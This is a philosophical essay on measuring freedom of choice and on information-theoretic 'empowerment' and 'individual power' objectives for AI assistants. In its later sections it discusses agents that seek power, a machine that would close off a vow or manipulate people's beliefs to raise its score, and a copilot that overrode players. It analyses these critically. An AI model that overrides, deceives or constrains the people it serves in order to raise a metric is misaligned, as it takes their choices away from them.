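A person may also want more options because she doesn't know what she will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed what this implies for how she ranks *menus*, the option sets from which she will choose one thing later. In this theorem ≽ means "is at least as good for her as", and her ranking has to satisfy two conditions:

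- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains: *A* ∪ *B* ≽ *A*.
- If adding *B* to *A* gains her nothing, then adding *B* still gains her nothing after *A* has grown: if *A* ∼ *A* ∪ *B*, then *A* ∪ *C* ∼ *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*.

Kreps proved that a person whose ranking is consistent and meets these conditions chooses between menus *as if* she were uncertain about her future tastes. Sadowski writes the value of a menu like this:

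*V*(*A*) = Σₛ π(*s*) × max *u*ₛ(*x*), taking the maximum over all *x* in *A*

Here *s* is a taste she might turn out to have, π(*s*) is the probability that she will have it, and *u*ₛ(*x*) is how good option *x* would be if she had taste *s*. For each possible taste, she finds the best option on the menu and multiplies its value by the probability of that taste. She then adds up the results.

Consider a school-leaver who might turn out like the novice or like the graduate.

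| If she turns out like | Convent | City job | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The graduate | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Let *p* be the probability that she turns out like the novice. Two menus each contain two options. The first, with the convent and the job, is worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), and the second, with the job and the course, is worth 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*). If the two tastes are equally likely, the first menu is worth 8 and the second 5. If *p* is only 1/10, the first is worth 6.4 and the second 7.4. They are worth the same at *p* = 1/5.

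If nobody thinks she could turn out like the novice, *p* is zero, and the convent and the job together are worth 6, the same as the job alone. A government that used this formula to plan its citizens' options would have to decide which tastes they might develop and how likely each was, and those decisions would revive most of the controversy about conceptions of the good.

One might try to learn the probabilities by watching how people choose between menus. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), Sadowski points out that the usual versions of the theory can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are. Only the product of the two enters the sum, so a taste that is half as likely but twice as intense has the same effect. Ahn and Sarver (2013) separate them by also using the choices she later makes from the menu. This helps describe someone who has already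 chosen, but officials deciding which options a child should have must decide before the child makes those choices.

Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse is very close to premise 2, and the novice violates it because she prefers a convent she can't leave to the same convent with a way out. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. This version fits her better, but it can no longer support the claim that more options are never worse.

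The philosopher Patrick Suppes doubts that people have the kind of utility function such formulas need. In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, he considers the suggestion that a rich enough function would already include the value of being free to choose later. He is "deeply sceptical" of this because people who maximise anything usually do so in a local and fragmentary way. He thinks that in many situations it is more reasonable to aim at later freedom of choice than at current expected utility. Anyone who takes this advice needs a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on utilities.

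### Carter's physical measure

Ian Carter has developed the most thorough measure of this kind. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview about his work, he explains that liberals often call for more freedom, or for equal freedom, and that these demands make sense only if we can say how much freedom a person has. He thinks they also assume that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning that it is valuable as freedom, whatever it allows a person to do.

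Carter argues that if we weight options by how good they are, we measure the value of what people can do rather than how much they can do. Garnett makes the same point by noting that if your apples are better than mine, it doesn't follow that you have more of them. Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka noticed that once we know the value of each specific freedom, a total for freedom adds nothing. They concluded that we don't need the total. Carter concludes instead that we need to calculate it without the values.

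*A Measure of Freedom* (1999) measures a person's overall freedom by the extent of the physical changes she could make to the world. This solves much of the problem of individuation. Describing a job as fifty possible desks hardly increases the amount of movement open to the person who could take it, just as cutting a field into fifty plots doesn't make the field bigger.

Carter counts combinations of actions rather than single actions. If a gunman tells a shopper to hand over her money or die, she can still keep either her money or her life, but she is no longer free to keep both.

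Carter separates three ideas that people tend to run together when they ask for a neutral measure:

- A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms.
- It is *value-neutral* if it doesn't imply that one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. This is a matter of degree, since the set can be large or small.
- It is *value-independent* if we can justify the definition without any ethical considerations.

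A policy can fail to be neutral even if it relies on a value-free measure. The hours of sunshine a town gets are a value-free quantity, but if a government spends its tourism budget in the sunniest towns, skiers can complain that it isn't neutral between them and sunbathers. Carter claims only that a measure of freedom should be value-free. He allows that it may not be very neutral, and that we may have ethical reasons for choosing it.

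Sugden asks why we should measure changes as a physicist would see them rather than as a biologist or an artist would. Carter grants that Sugden may have shown that no measure is independent of values, but replies that he never needed such a measure. Garnett largely agrees. He thinks that our reasons for valuing opportunity can tell us which kind of opportunity to measure, and so that the dispute is about which measure is best, not whether one is possible.

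That seems right, so premise 3 is true if taken literally. But it would be strange to try to increase the physical extent of what people can do. The farmer's tractor moves tonnes of soil, while a nun at prayer moves a little air, so a government trying to increase the total might do better to open a quarry to the public than a library.

The measure also has trouble with variety. Carter argues that somebody who can choose between 21 brands of washing powder isn't three times as free as somebody who can choose between 7, because only the first brand gives her the new option of washing her clothes. The philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out that this doesn't fit Carter's formula, because adding up combinations counts washing clothes once with each brand. Carter accepted that the formula might be wrong.

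A better formula might not be enough, because some differences that people care about are hardly physical. Garnett compares a list of fifty different wines with a list of fifty merlots. The bottles have much the same physical effects, but the first list is clearly more varied.

### Traffic lights in London and churches in Albania

Charles Taylor's essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) contains the best-known argument against measuring freedom by quantity. Taylor compares London with Albania, where the communist government had banned religion. Londoners could worship as they liked, but they had far more traffic lights. Suppose a Londoner has to stop at seventy red lights a week, while an Albanian who would have gone to church on Sundays is stopped once. Albania is then the freer country if we only count restrictions.

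Taylor thinks this is absurd because some of people's purposes matter much more than others. A rule about when to cross a junction barely affects anything a person cares about, while a ban on worship may take away what her life is organised around. We can't compare the two countries without judging which purposes matter more.

Carter wrote his doctoral thesis partly in reply to such critics. In *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, he argues that a physical measure of freedom only seems to conflict with our intuitions because its critics misunderstand how measurement works and how to tell one act from another. Taylor's case looks quite different if we count combinations of actions.

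Suppose a day has three parts, and in each part a person can worship, shop or read. She can spend the day in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. If traffic stops her from shopping in the morning, 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways remain. A ban on worship applies all day, so it leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

To suppress religion, a government has to not only lock churches but also watch people and stop them from meeting, printing and teaching. Albania had few traffic lights partly because it banned private car ownership, which restricted movement far more than traffic lights would have. Londoners were therefore freer than Albanians on any sensible physical measure.

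This answer is convincing about Albania, but it depends on religious persecution usually involving a great deal of physical restriction. A government could forbid people to make the sign of the cross and otherwise leave them alone. The physical loss would be tiny, but many believers would consider it terrible.

Carter can still condemn this government. He says that the extent of people's freedom and the value of their specific freedoms both matter, so a ban can be very wrong even if it reduces the extent only slightly. But anyone who decides policy this way also has to measure the value of specific freedoms, and that requires the judgements he kept out of his measure of extent.

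Kramer prefers a single measure that multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by how much those actions matter, so the ban on the sign of the cross could count as a large loss. Carter objects that this confuses how much freedom people have with how much good it does them. Kramer's measure is still closer to what Taylor wanted.

### What the measures can tell a government

Suppose a government can afford to create either twenty similar insurance jobs or one new convent, and wants to know which would add more to people's options.

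| Measure | Which adds more | Judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | The jobs, by 20 to 1 | How finely to describe options |
| People's own preferences | The convent for the novice, the jobs for the graduate | How to compare one person's gain with another's |
| Reasonable preferences | The jobs, if no reasonable person would enter a convent | Which preferences are reasonable |
| Diversity | Probably the convent | Which differences matter, and how much |
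| Possible future tastes | Depends on the probabilities | Which tastes people might develop |
| Physical extent | Probably the jobs | Why physical change is what matters |

Once somebody has fixed the list of options, counting them is value-free, and so is Carter's measure. Officials can apply either without judging whether prayer is better than selling insurance, but they still need a reason to want a higher score. *Measuring freedom, and its value* points out that more freedom is always better, other things being equal, only if freedom is valuable in itself. The novice doesn't believe that freedom is valuable in itself, so a government that pursued a higher score for its own sake would breach neutrality of justification, even though the score is value-free.

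The case for maximising options could instead rest on the more modest claim that options are useful to people. That would require a measure of how useful they are, which neither the number of options nor their physical extent provides. Measures based on preferences, attributes or future tastes come closer, but most of them require somebody to decide which lives to take into account. The exception is a measure based on the person's own preferences, which is neutral in the sense that officials defer to her, but those preferences are also the easiest basis for a government to manipulate.

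Garnett would combine quantity, variety and the value of specific freedoms, giving quantity more weight when we have stronger reasons to be neutral. He admits that only philosophical argument can settle the weights. His measure is probably the most sensible one for a real government to aim at, though it makes neutrality a matter of degree.

One ranking would be acceptable to everyone, whatever their conception of the good, provided people can ignore options they don't want. It ranks *T* at least as high as *S* only if *T* contains everything in *S*. If *T* lacks even one option in *S*, a person whose life depends on that option is worse off with *T* and can reject any ranking that puts *T* above *S*. This ranking doesn't require counting options, weighting them or listing reasonable tastes.

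This rule can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other, which is rare. Ten options can form 1,024 different sets, which make 523,776 pairs. One set contains the other in only 58,025 of these pairs, or about 11 per cent. With twenty options, the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent. Most policies that governments argue about, including the new road across the farmer's field, involve pairs in which neither set contains the other.

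## Empowerment as a quantity for a machine to maximise

When neither of two option sets contains the other, a government can leave them unranked and let people argue about which is better, but a machine has to act without waiting for the argument to end. Engineers who want a machine to enlarge people's options therefore need a way to compare every situation it might bring about, and they usually give each situation a number. The best-known number is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment* as a measure of control for any agent, from a bacterium to a person.

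They noticed that some very different advantages all give their holders more options. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They sum up the advice that follows from their measure as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of later work, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. They add that there seems to be a consensus in favour of being rich, healthy and free, though the novice, who intends to own nothing and obey her superiors, does not share it.

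### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment is defined in terms of *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a friend picks one of eight cards at random. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so we need three questions to find the card, and our uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four of the cards are red and four are black, and she tells us the colour, four possibilities remain. Our uncertainty falls to 2 bits, so the mutual information between the colour and the card is 1 bit.

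Now let *A* be what an agent does and *S* the state it is in some time later. Their mutual information is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)], adding over all actions *a* and states *s*

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of an action, *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that this action leads to state *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of that state. The sum is large if someone who saw only the resulting state could work out which action the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value the sum can take for any choice of *p*(*a*), so it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it is likely to do.

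If a person has four buttons, her empowerment is zero when they all open the same door and 2 bits when each opens a different door. Noise reduces empowerment. If she has two buttons for two doors, and each button opens its own door nine times in ten and the other door otherwise, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

In a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* explains that a machine that maximises its own empowerment in such a world moves to the state from which it can reach the most future states. An assistant can maximise a person's empowerment instead.

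### One convent, one farm and four jobs

Suppose an assistant can give a school-leaver one of two sets of options. The first is life in a convent or on a farm, and the second is four city jobs, in insurance, teaching, nursing and law.

The convent and the farm are two reachable states, so they give the school-leaver log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. The four jobs give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would open the jobs. If the designer had instead recorded all four jobs as the single state "works in the city", with no change to the school-leaver or the city, the jobs would give her log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the same assistant would open the convent and the farm.

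This is the problem of individuation again, and the logarithm does not solve it. Klyubin and colleagues raise it by asking whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The answer depends on whether we count only which page is open afterwards or also what the reader sees and feels while turning it. They propose that two actions differ only if the agent can perceive a difference in their results. That works for a simple robot with a fixed set of sensors, but a person can perceive far more differences than any designer can record, so somebody has to choose which ones to count.

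Salge and colleagues accept that anyone using the measure still has to make several choices that can affect the result. The designer of an assistant has to decide at least four things.

The first is the list of states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) gives the agent a sensor that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. If the sensor records a person's salary but not whether she prays, opening a convent adds almost nothing to her measured empowerment.

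The designer also decides what counts as an action. If the designer defines a person's actions as keystrokes on a computer, an assistant can greatly increase her empowerment without affecting where she lives or works.

Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open* that the measure detects only what the agent can reach within the chosen number of steps. If a convent admits women after a two-year trial, a measure with a one-year horizon does not count joining it as an option.

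The last is noise. Without it, a person could put a chair in infinitely many positions, and her empowerment would be infinite. Adding noise makes positions that are close together indistinguishable, which keeps the number finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) aptly calls this kind of decision a "resolution convention", since a different convention gives a different number.

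The list of states and the time horizon can together create a large gap in empowerment between ways of life. Suppose the school-leaver can change jobs every year for five years. If a state records only her current job, the four jobs still give her 2 bits. If it records her whole career, the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible careers give her 10 bits, and a ten-year horizon would give her 20. The convent and the farm, if both are commitments for life, give her 1 bit at any horizon. So a designer who records whole careers has built the graduate's idea of a good life into the measure, perhaps without noticing.

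After her vows, a nun has only one career open to her, so her empowerment, measured over careers, is zero bits. Salge and colleagues remark that, from the point of view of empowerment, zero is equivalent to the agent's death. They have in mind an organism with no perceivable influence on its world, and a nun has plenty of influence on hers if the states are detailed enough to include her garden. But an assistant whose designer recorded only careers would give her the same score after her vows as after her death.

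### A board of useless switches

Klyubin and colleagues think the measure's greatest strength is that nobody has to assign meanings to the states from outside. They also recognise that the measure can therefore favour useless abilities. If evolution selected for empowerment, an animal living in total darkness would lose its eyes, because it could see nothing with them. But if the animal could make a flash that it could see, evolution would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was any use.

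*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this remark. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides what will respond to her.

The robot can block all four goals and connect her to a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each of three moves she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences of states, or 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the switches and let her pursue her goals. She can then reach one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, although she could then attain nothing she might want. The difference grows without limit as switches or moves are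 added.

This example is artificial, and real assistants rarely have to choose between a person's goals and a board of switches. But setting notification preferences on a new phone is a familiar case of a similar error, in which people are given more options instead of help with their goals.

Empowerment also does not depend on whether a person knows which action leads where. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan that shuffling the keys of an interface leaves the information between command and result unchanged. If somebody secretly rewires the buttons in a lift so that each still leads reliably to a different floor, the passengers' empowerment is unchanged, but they will get out on the wrong floors.

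### Averaging over possible goals

If empowerment goes wrong because it leaves goals out, the obvious repair is to average over many possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues do this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), with a measure called POWER. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an agent with that function tries to collect as much reward as it can. An agent's POWER in a given state is the best value it could achieve from there, averaged over reward functions drawn at random. (The full definition also leaves out the present state's reward and adjusts for how much the agent discounts the future.) The calculation closely resembles Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, with reward functions in place of future tastes.

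The assumption about goals is now in the distribution we draw from. Suppose each of the school-leaver's possible futures gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. The better of two such scores averages 2/3 and the best of four averages 4/5, so the four jobs rank higher. But suppose we think anyone who would hate one city job would hate the others just as much. The four jobs then share one score, which averages 1/2, so the convent and the farm rank higher.

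Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that optimal agents tend to gain power for themselves under a wide range of reward functions. They meant this as a warning and didn't propose POWER as something for a machine to give people.

Two other methods try to stop a machine from closing off options by accident. If we reward a robot only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way. In *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the machine makes states harder to reach than they would be in a baseline, such as the world if it had done nothing. The penalty averages these losses over all states, and making other states easier to reach doesn't offset it.

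*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, uses a list of reward functions unrelated to the machine's task. It penalises an action according to how much the action changes the machine's ability to pursue each of them, compared with doing nothing. It penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the machine from acquiring power.

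| Measure | What it adds up or averages | Where the assumption about goals enters |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Distinguishable results of an agent's actions | Which results count as different |
| POWER | Best achievable value under random reward functions | How likely each reward function is |
| Relative reachability | States that have become harder to reach | Which states are listed, and the baseline |
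| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in the ability to pursue extra rewards | Which extra rewards are listed, and the baseline |

These penalties work well for discouraging a machine from breaking vases, but they apply in much the same way to helping someone take an irrevocable vow. Suppose the school-leaver has six possible futures: the convent, the farm and the four jobs. If a machine helps her into a job she can leave, all six remain reachable and the penalty is zero. If it helps her take a vow that nobody can undo, five of the six become unreachable, and the penalty is 5/6 of the largest possible. A designer could remove this penalty by leaving the other five futures off the list, but then the penalty would not discourage the machine from closing them to anyone else.

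Another difficulty, which Heitzig and Potham point out, is that both methods measure what the machine can still bring about. If the machine changes the lock on a farmer's barn and keeps the only key, the farmer is locked out, but the measure does not fall because the machine can open the barn as easily as before.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham therefore measure what the person can attain. Their proposal is theoretical, supported by proofs and small imaginary cases but not by trials with people. The machine has a model of how the world works and a list of possible goals for each person. A goal is something the person might want to be true, such as that she is a nun or owns a farm, and the machine represents it as the set of states in which it is true. The list must satisfy *Coverage*, which requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal. The machine also has a model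 of how each person would behave if she had a given goal, but it never estimates which goal she actually has.

A person's *goal-attainment capability* for a goal, written *C*, is roughly the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced for delay. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if the process has ended without her attaining it. Otherwise it is a discount factor, less than 1, multiplied by the average capability she will have at the next step. With a factor of 0.9, a goal she is certain to attain in two steps has a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms for capability that many formulas satisfy, and say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

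They then combine her capabilities into her *individual power*:

*Power* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*z*, adding over every goal *g* on the list

If she can attain any of *k* goals with certainty, her power is log₂ *k* bits, which looks much like empowerment. The exponent *z*, which must be greater than 1, expresses a preference for reliability. With *z* = 2, two certain goals give a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1 bit, while four goals she would attain half the time give 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

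On the board of switches, this measure gives the sensible answer, because none of the four goals can be reached with the board and all of them can be reached without it. In less extreme conditions the two measures often agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. Every outcome was on the list of goals, so there were no useless switches. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

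### The Neutrality axiom and the list of goals

Under the Neutrality axiom, no goal gets extra weight for being noble, popular or profitable. If we swap a person's capability for becoming a nun with her capability for becoming a lawyer, her power stays the same.

This is a real form of neutrality, and most governments would fail to meet it, but it applies only between the entries on the list. If the list has one entry for religious life and fifty for jobs in insurance, the machine can satisfy the axiom while giving insurance fifty times the weight of religious life. Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that some goals may appear "in much more variations than others" and that some are much broader than others.

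Listing every possible goal does not avoid the problem. Suppose we count every possible set of the school-leaver's six futures as a goal, so that "the convent or the farm" is one goal and "any job except law" is another. There are 2⁶ = 64 such sets. If the machine opens the convent and the farm, she can attain any goal that includes at least one of them, which is 48 of the 64, or 5.58 bits. If it opens the four jobs, she can attain 60, or 5.91 bits. The four jobs still score higher, though by much less than before.

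If we count the four jobs as one state, there are three futures and eight sets of futures. The convent and the farm together give her 6 attainable goals, or 2.58 bits, and the city gives her 4, or 2 bits, so the ranking reverses again. Listing every goal therefore treats all goals alike only relative to a particular way of dividing futures into states.

Heitzig and Potham suggest another repair, making each single state of the machine's model a goal so that nobody has to write a list. But in an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they considered single states implausibly specific as goals and noted that such a list causes problems when somebody refines the model. If a more detailed model divides an office job into fifty desks, it adds forty-nine goals. Each position of the useless switches would also become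 a goal, so the board would score highly again.

Another axiom is that adding a goal a person cannot attain never changes her power, which is awkward for people with unusual aims. The man who wanted to become a priest in an atheist state gets the same score whether or not the priesthood is on his list of goals, and if the state offers him twenty sports instead, his power is at least log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The machine would have some reason to open the priesthood to him, since any attainable goal adds to the sum, but exactly as much reason to open a twenty-first sport.

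### How long the menu should be

Heitzig and Potham's measure has a clear advantage over empowerment when people make mistakes. A machine maximising empowerment would give a person as many options as possible, whereas one maximising their measure would stop adding options at some point, because having many options makes it harder for her to pick the one she wants.

They assume that each option leads to a different goal and that a person chooses imperfectly. Her *rationality* is a number *b*. If *b* is zero she picks at random, and as *b* rises she becomes more likely to pick the right option. With *k* options, the chance that she gets what she wants is

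*C* = e^*b* / (e^*b* + *k* − 1)

Her power is then log₂ (*k* × *C*^*z*). Adding an option raises *k* but lowers *C* for every goal. The two effects balance at

*k* = (e^*b* − 1) / (*z* − 1)

With *b* = 3 and *z* = 2, the best menu has (20.09 − 1) / 1, or about 19, options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting what she wants | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | 0 bits |
| 5 | 83 per cent | 1.80 bits |
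| 19 | 53 per cent | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17 per cent | 1.51 bits |

She gets the wrong thing from the best menu almost half the time, which is a little surprising. With *z* = 2, the chance of success at the best length is close to one half for anyone who chooses reasonably well, not only when *b* = 3. A designer who finds that too low can raise *z* to 3, which cuts the menu to 9 or 10 options and raises the chance to about 70 per cent. Lowering *z* to 1.5 gives a menu of 38.

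Heitzig and Potham consider *z* = 2 the natural choice, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of *k* outcomes then has log₂ *k* bits, and a person whose outcome is entirely random has −log₂ *k*. The symmetry is elegant, but we can't infer from it how often people would accept the wrong option in return for a longer menu. The graduate might accept it quite often. The novice would like a menu with only the convent on it, from which she could never pick wrongly, but that menu has the lowest score in the table.

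The formula also accounts only for the harm of choosing badly. As *b* rises, the best menu grows without limit, so no menu is too long for somebody who never makes mistakes. The people in Velleman's and Schelling's cases make no mistakes, but extra options still harm them because of how other people respond. A sufficiently rich model of the world could include those responses, and a person's list of goals could include never having been asked, though it would be one goal among many.

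### What the machine would do about a vow

Heitzig and Potham also work out that a machine with their objective would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, both because people give commands by mistake and because obeying ends a person's power to change her mind. But it would eventually obey, since otherwise she could never attain the goal. In one of their examples, the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by 1 per cent, and the machine asks once before acting. That seems about right for a novice in a religious order, which will also ask her whether she is sure.

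The machine in that example counts only people's present power, but the full objective also includes their power at every later time, and a vow scores much worse over a whole life. The school-leaver again has six futures and can move freely between them, except that she can't leave the convent once she enters it. Until then, she has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of power. Afterwards she has none, because only one goal is attainable. If the machine closed the convent to her, she would have log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for life.

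With the main parameters of Heitzig and Potham's formula set to 1, each year carries a penalty of 2^(−power). The penalty is 1/6 for a year with six attainable futures, 1/5 for a year with five, and 1 for a year under the vow. If *q* is the chance that she will take the vow, the expected penalty for each later year with the convent open is *q* + (1 − *q*)/6. This is more than 1/5, the penalty with the convent closed, whenever *q* is above 0.04. So over a long enough period, a machine that could close the convent would have reason to do so if it expected more than one woman in 25 to enter.

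This result follows from the machine's design. Heitzig and Potham say their machine would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected them not to use them. The measure treats any permanent loss of options as disempowerment, so it cannot distinguish a woman who disables herself from one who becomes a nun. A designer could soften the result by having the machine give less weight to the distant future, but the machine would then also do less to prevent real harm that comes later.

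Discounting causes a separate problem because it gives distant goals less weight. The farmer hopes to hand over the farm in 20 years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year and *z* = 2, this goal adds only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, to the sum, even if he is certain to achieve it. A job that the graduate is certain to have in one year adds 0.81, about 55 times as much. The Neutrality axiom permits this because it applies after the discount.

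### From one person to many

A machine that serves many people also has to compare one person's power with another's. Heitzig and Potham combine them like this:

*Total power* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × *power of each person*)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the machine avoids inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people, if one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 and the total is 0.68 bits. If both have 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the total is 1 bit. Moving power from the stronger person to the weaker one raises the total.

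The formula also protects a person's last choice between two certain goals. With ξ = 1, taking a person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain, however large, to one other person who starts with 1 bit. More generally, the loss outweighs the combined gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 such people, which is three when ξ = 2. Outweighing the gains of 1,000 people would take a ξ of about 10. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by comparing it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

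This rule is humane towards people who lack options against their will, but it treats people who chose to give up their options the same way, which is peculiar. Suppose the novice has taken her vows and has 0 bits, while the graduate has 4. With ξ = 1, an extra bit for the novice reduces the sum by 1/2, and an extra bit for the graduate reduces it by 1/32. The machine would therefore give the novice's bit 16 times as much weight and put most of its effort into her, even though she had asked to be left alone.

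Heitzig and Potham call six of the parameters *normative*, meaning that they express judgements about what matters:

- how much a person's distant goals count compared with her near ones
- how strongly the machine prefers reliable goals to a larger number of uncertain ones (*z*)
- how strongly it avoids inequality between people (ξ)
- how much people's future power counts compared with their present power
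- how strongly it avoids inequality between one time and another
- how strongly it avoids uncertainty

They derive the general form of the equations from axioms, but somebody still has to set these parameters. A person who trusts God to provide and a person who insures heavily against loss could reasonably disagree about the last parameter.

The formula leaves out Raz's third condition of autonomy, independence. Heitzig and Potham recognise that their machine might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if this helped everyone to attain more goals. They suggest an extra penalty to discourage such lying. Without it, a person the machine had successfully manipulated would score higher than one it had told the truth.

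### The case for not asking what people want

*Assistance games* take a seemingly simpler approach, in which a machine starts out uncertain about a person's preferences and learns them by interacting with her. Heitzig and Potham point out that goals change and are hard to identify from outside. They also worry that a machine acting on a mistaken model of a person's goals may seriously harm her while scoring well by its own standard.

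Their alternative needs less information about individuals, because they expect designers to build the list of possible goals from general statistical data, such as that in a large language model. In the earlier version, they say that the only parts of the machine's model that depend much on meaning are people's habits and expectations of each other. They say that building a machine around people's values or a list of fundamental capabilities would require a much deeper understanding of human life.

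The argument has some force. An assistant that wrongly concludes that the farmer wants to leave may start making the farm easier to sell. One that keeps both possibilities open will do less damage if it is wrong about him, and he doesn't have to let it study him. Not knowing someone's goals is also a neutral reason to protect their options, since it doesn't assume that a life full of choices is better.

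But general data may not be neutral between ways of life. People have written far more about careers than about enclosed religious orders, and have distinguished between careers more finely, so a list drawn from their writing might well contain many more entries that suit the graduate. Heitzig and Potham themselves worry that a poor choice of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate lists. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a machine maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of list. On this measure, the easiest way to give people more power is to list more goals they can already attain.

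Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise, in which the machine could start without any view about a person's goals, learn about them gradually, and weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. This would largely solve the problem of the vow. If all six futures are open and their weights add up to 1, her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the machine puts the probability that she wants to be a nun at 90 per cent, then after the vow her power is log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits. The vow therefore reduces her power by 0.15 bits instead of 2.58, and the machine has little reason to close the convent.

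The compromise uses the novice's own conception of the good, so it loses the advantage of not needing to know it. The designer also has to decide how quickly the machine learns and forgets. If it learns fast, it will soon be working for the life she seems to want now, and may neglect the options she would need if she changed her mind. If it learns slowly, it will keep steering her away from the convent for some time after she has announced that she is going.

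## What happens when assistants are built to empower people

Researchers can partly test by experiment whether a machine can help people without knowing what they want. Since 2020 they have built several assistants designed to do this, first in simulated worlds and then for people writing software.

### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

In the simplest test, a simulated person on a grid wants to reach one of the squares, but blocks too heavy for her to move stand in the way. A robot can move the blocks but doesn't know which square she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared two such robots. One watched her movements, guessed her goal and tried to help her reach it. The other ignored her goal and moved the blocks to maximise the number of different arrangements of person and blocks that could follow.

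They ran 100 trials with the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side of her. The average number of steps leaves out the trials in which she never arrived.

| What the robot did | Person reached her goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two squares, one of them right | 100 per cent | 2.6 |
| Guessed between two squares, both wrong | 55 per cent | 3.3 |
| Guessed among all the squares | 50 per cent | 2.3 |
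| Increased her empowerment | 100 per cent | 4.8 |

Guessing the person's goal was better when the robot had a short and correct list of possible goals, and much worse when it didn't. The robot failed by pushing a block onto the square the person wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, so the block stayed there.

This supports Heitzig and Potham's worry about machines that act on a mistaken idea of someone's goals. But every goal on the grid is to reach a particular square, and clearing a path to one square rarely interferes with reaching another. No one on the grid has a goal like that of the novice, who wants to live behind walls.

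Du and colleagues also tested 20 real people on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. One version of the copilot earned reward only for successful landings. The other also earned a bonus for positions from which the craft could drift to widely scattered places, a rough proxy for empowerment. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts with the second copilot and 17 per cent with the first. They also found parts of the game easier with the second, but they didn't report significantly more control over the craft after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

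The empowerment bonus helped only when its weight was small. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering preserves options, since a craft in the air can still come down anywhere and a craft on the ground cannot. The copilot helped because somebody had decided in advance that the point of the game was to land, and rewarded it for landing. Taking vows also closes off options for the novice, so an assistant with no reward for helping her take them would have reason to keep her from doing so.

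### What a person tends to do

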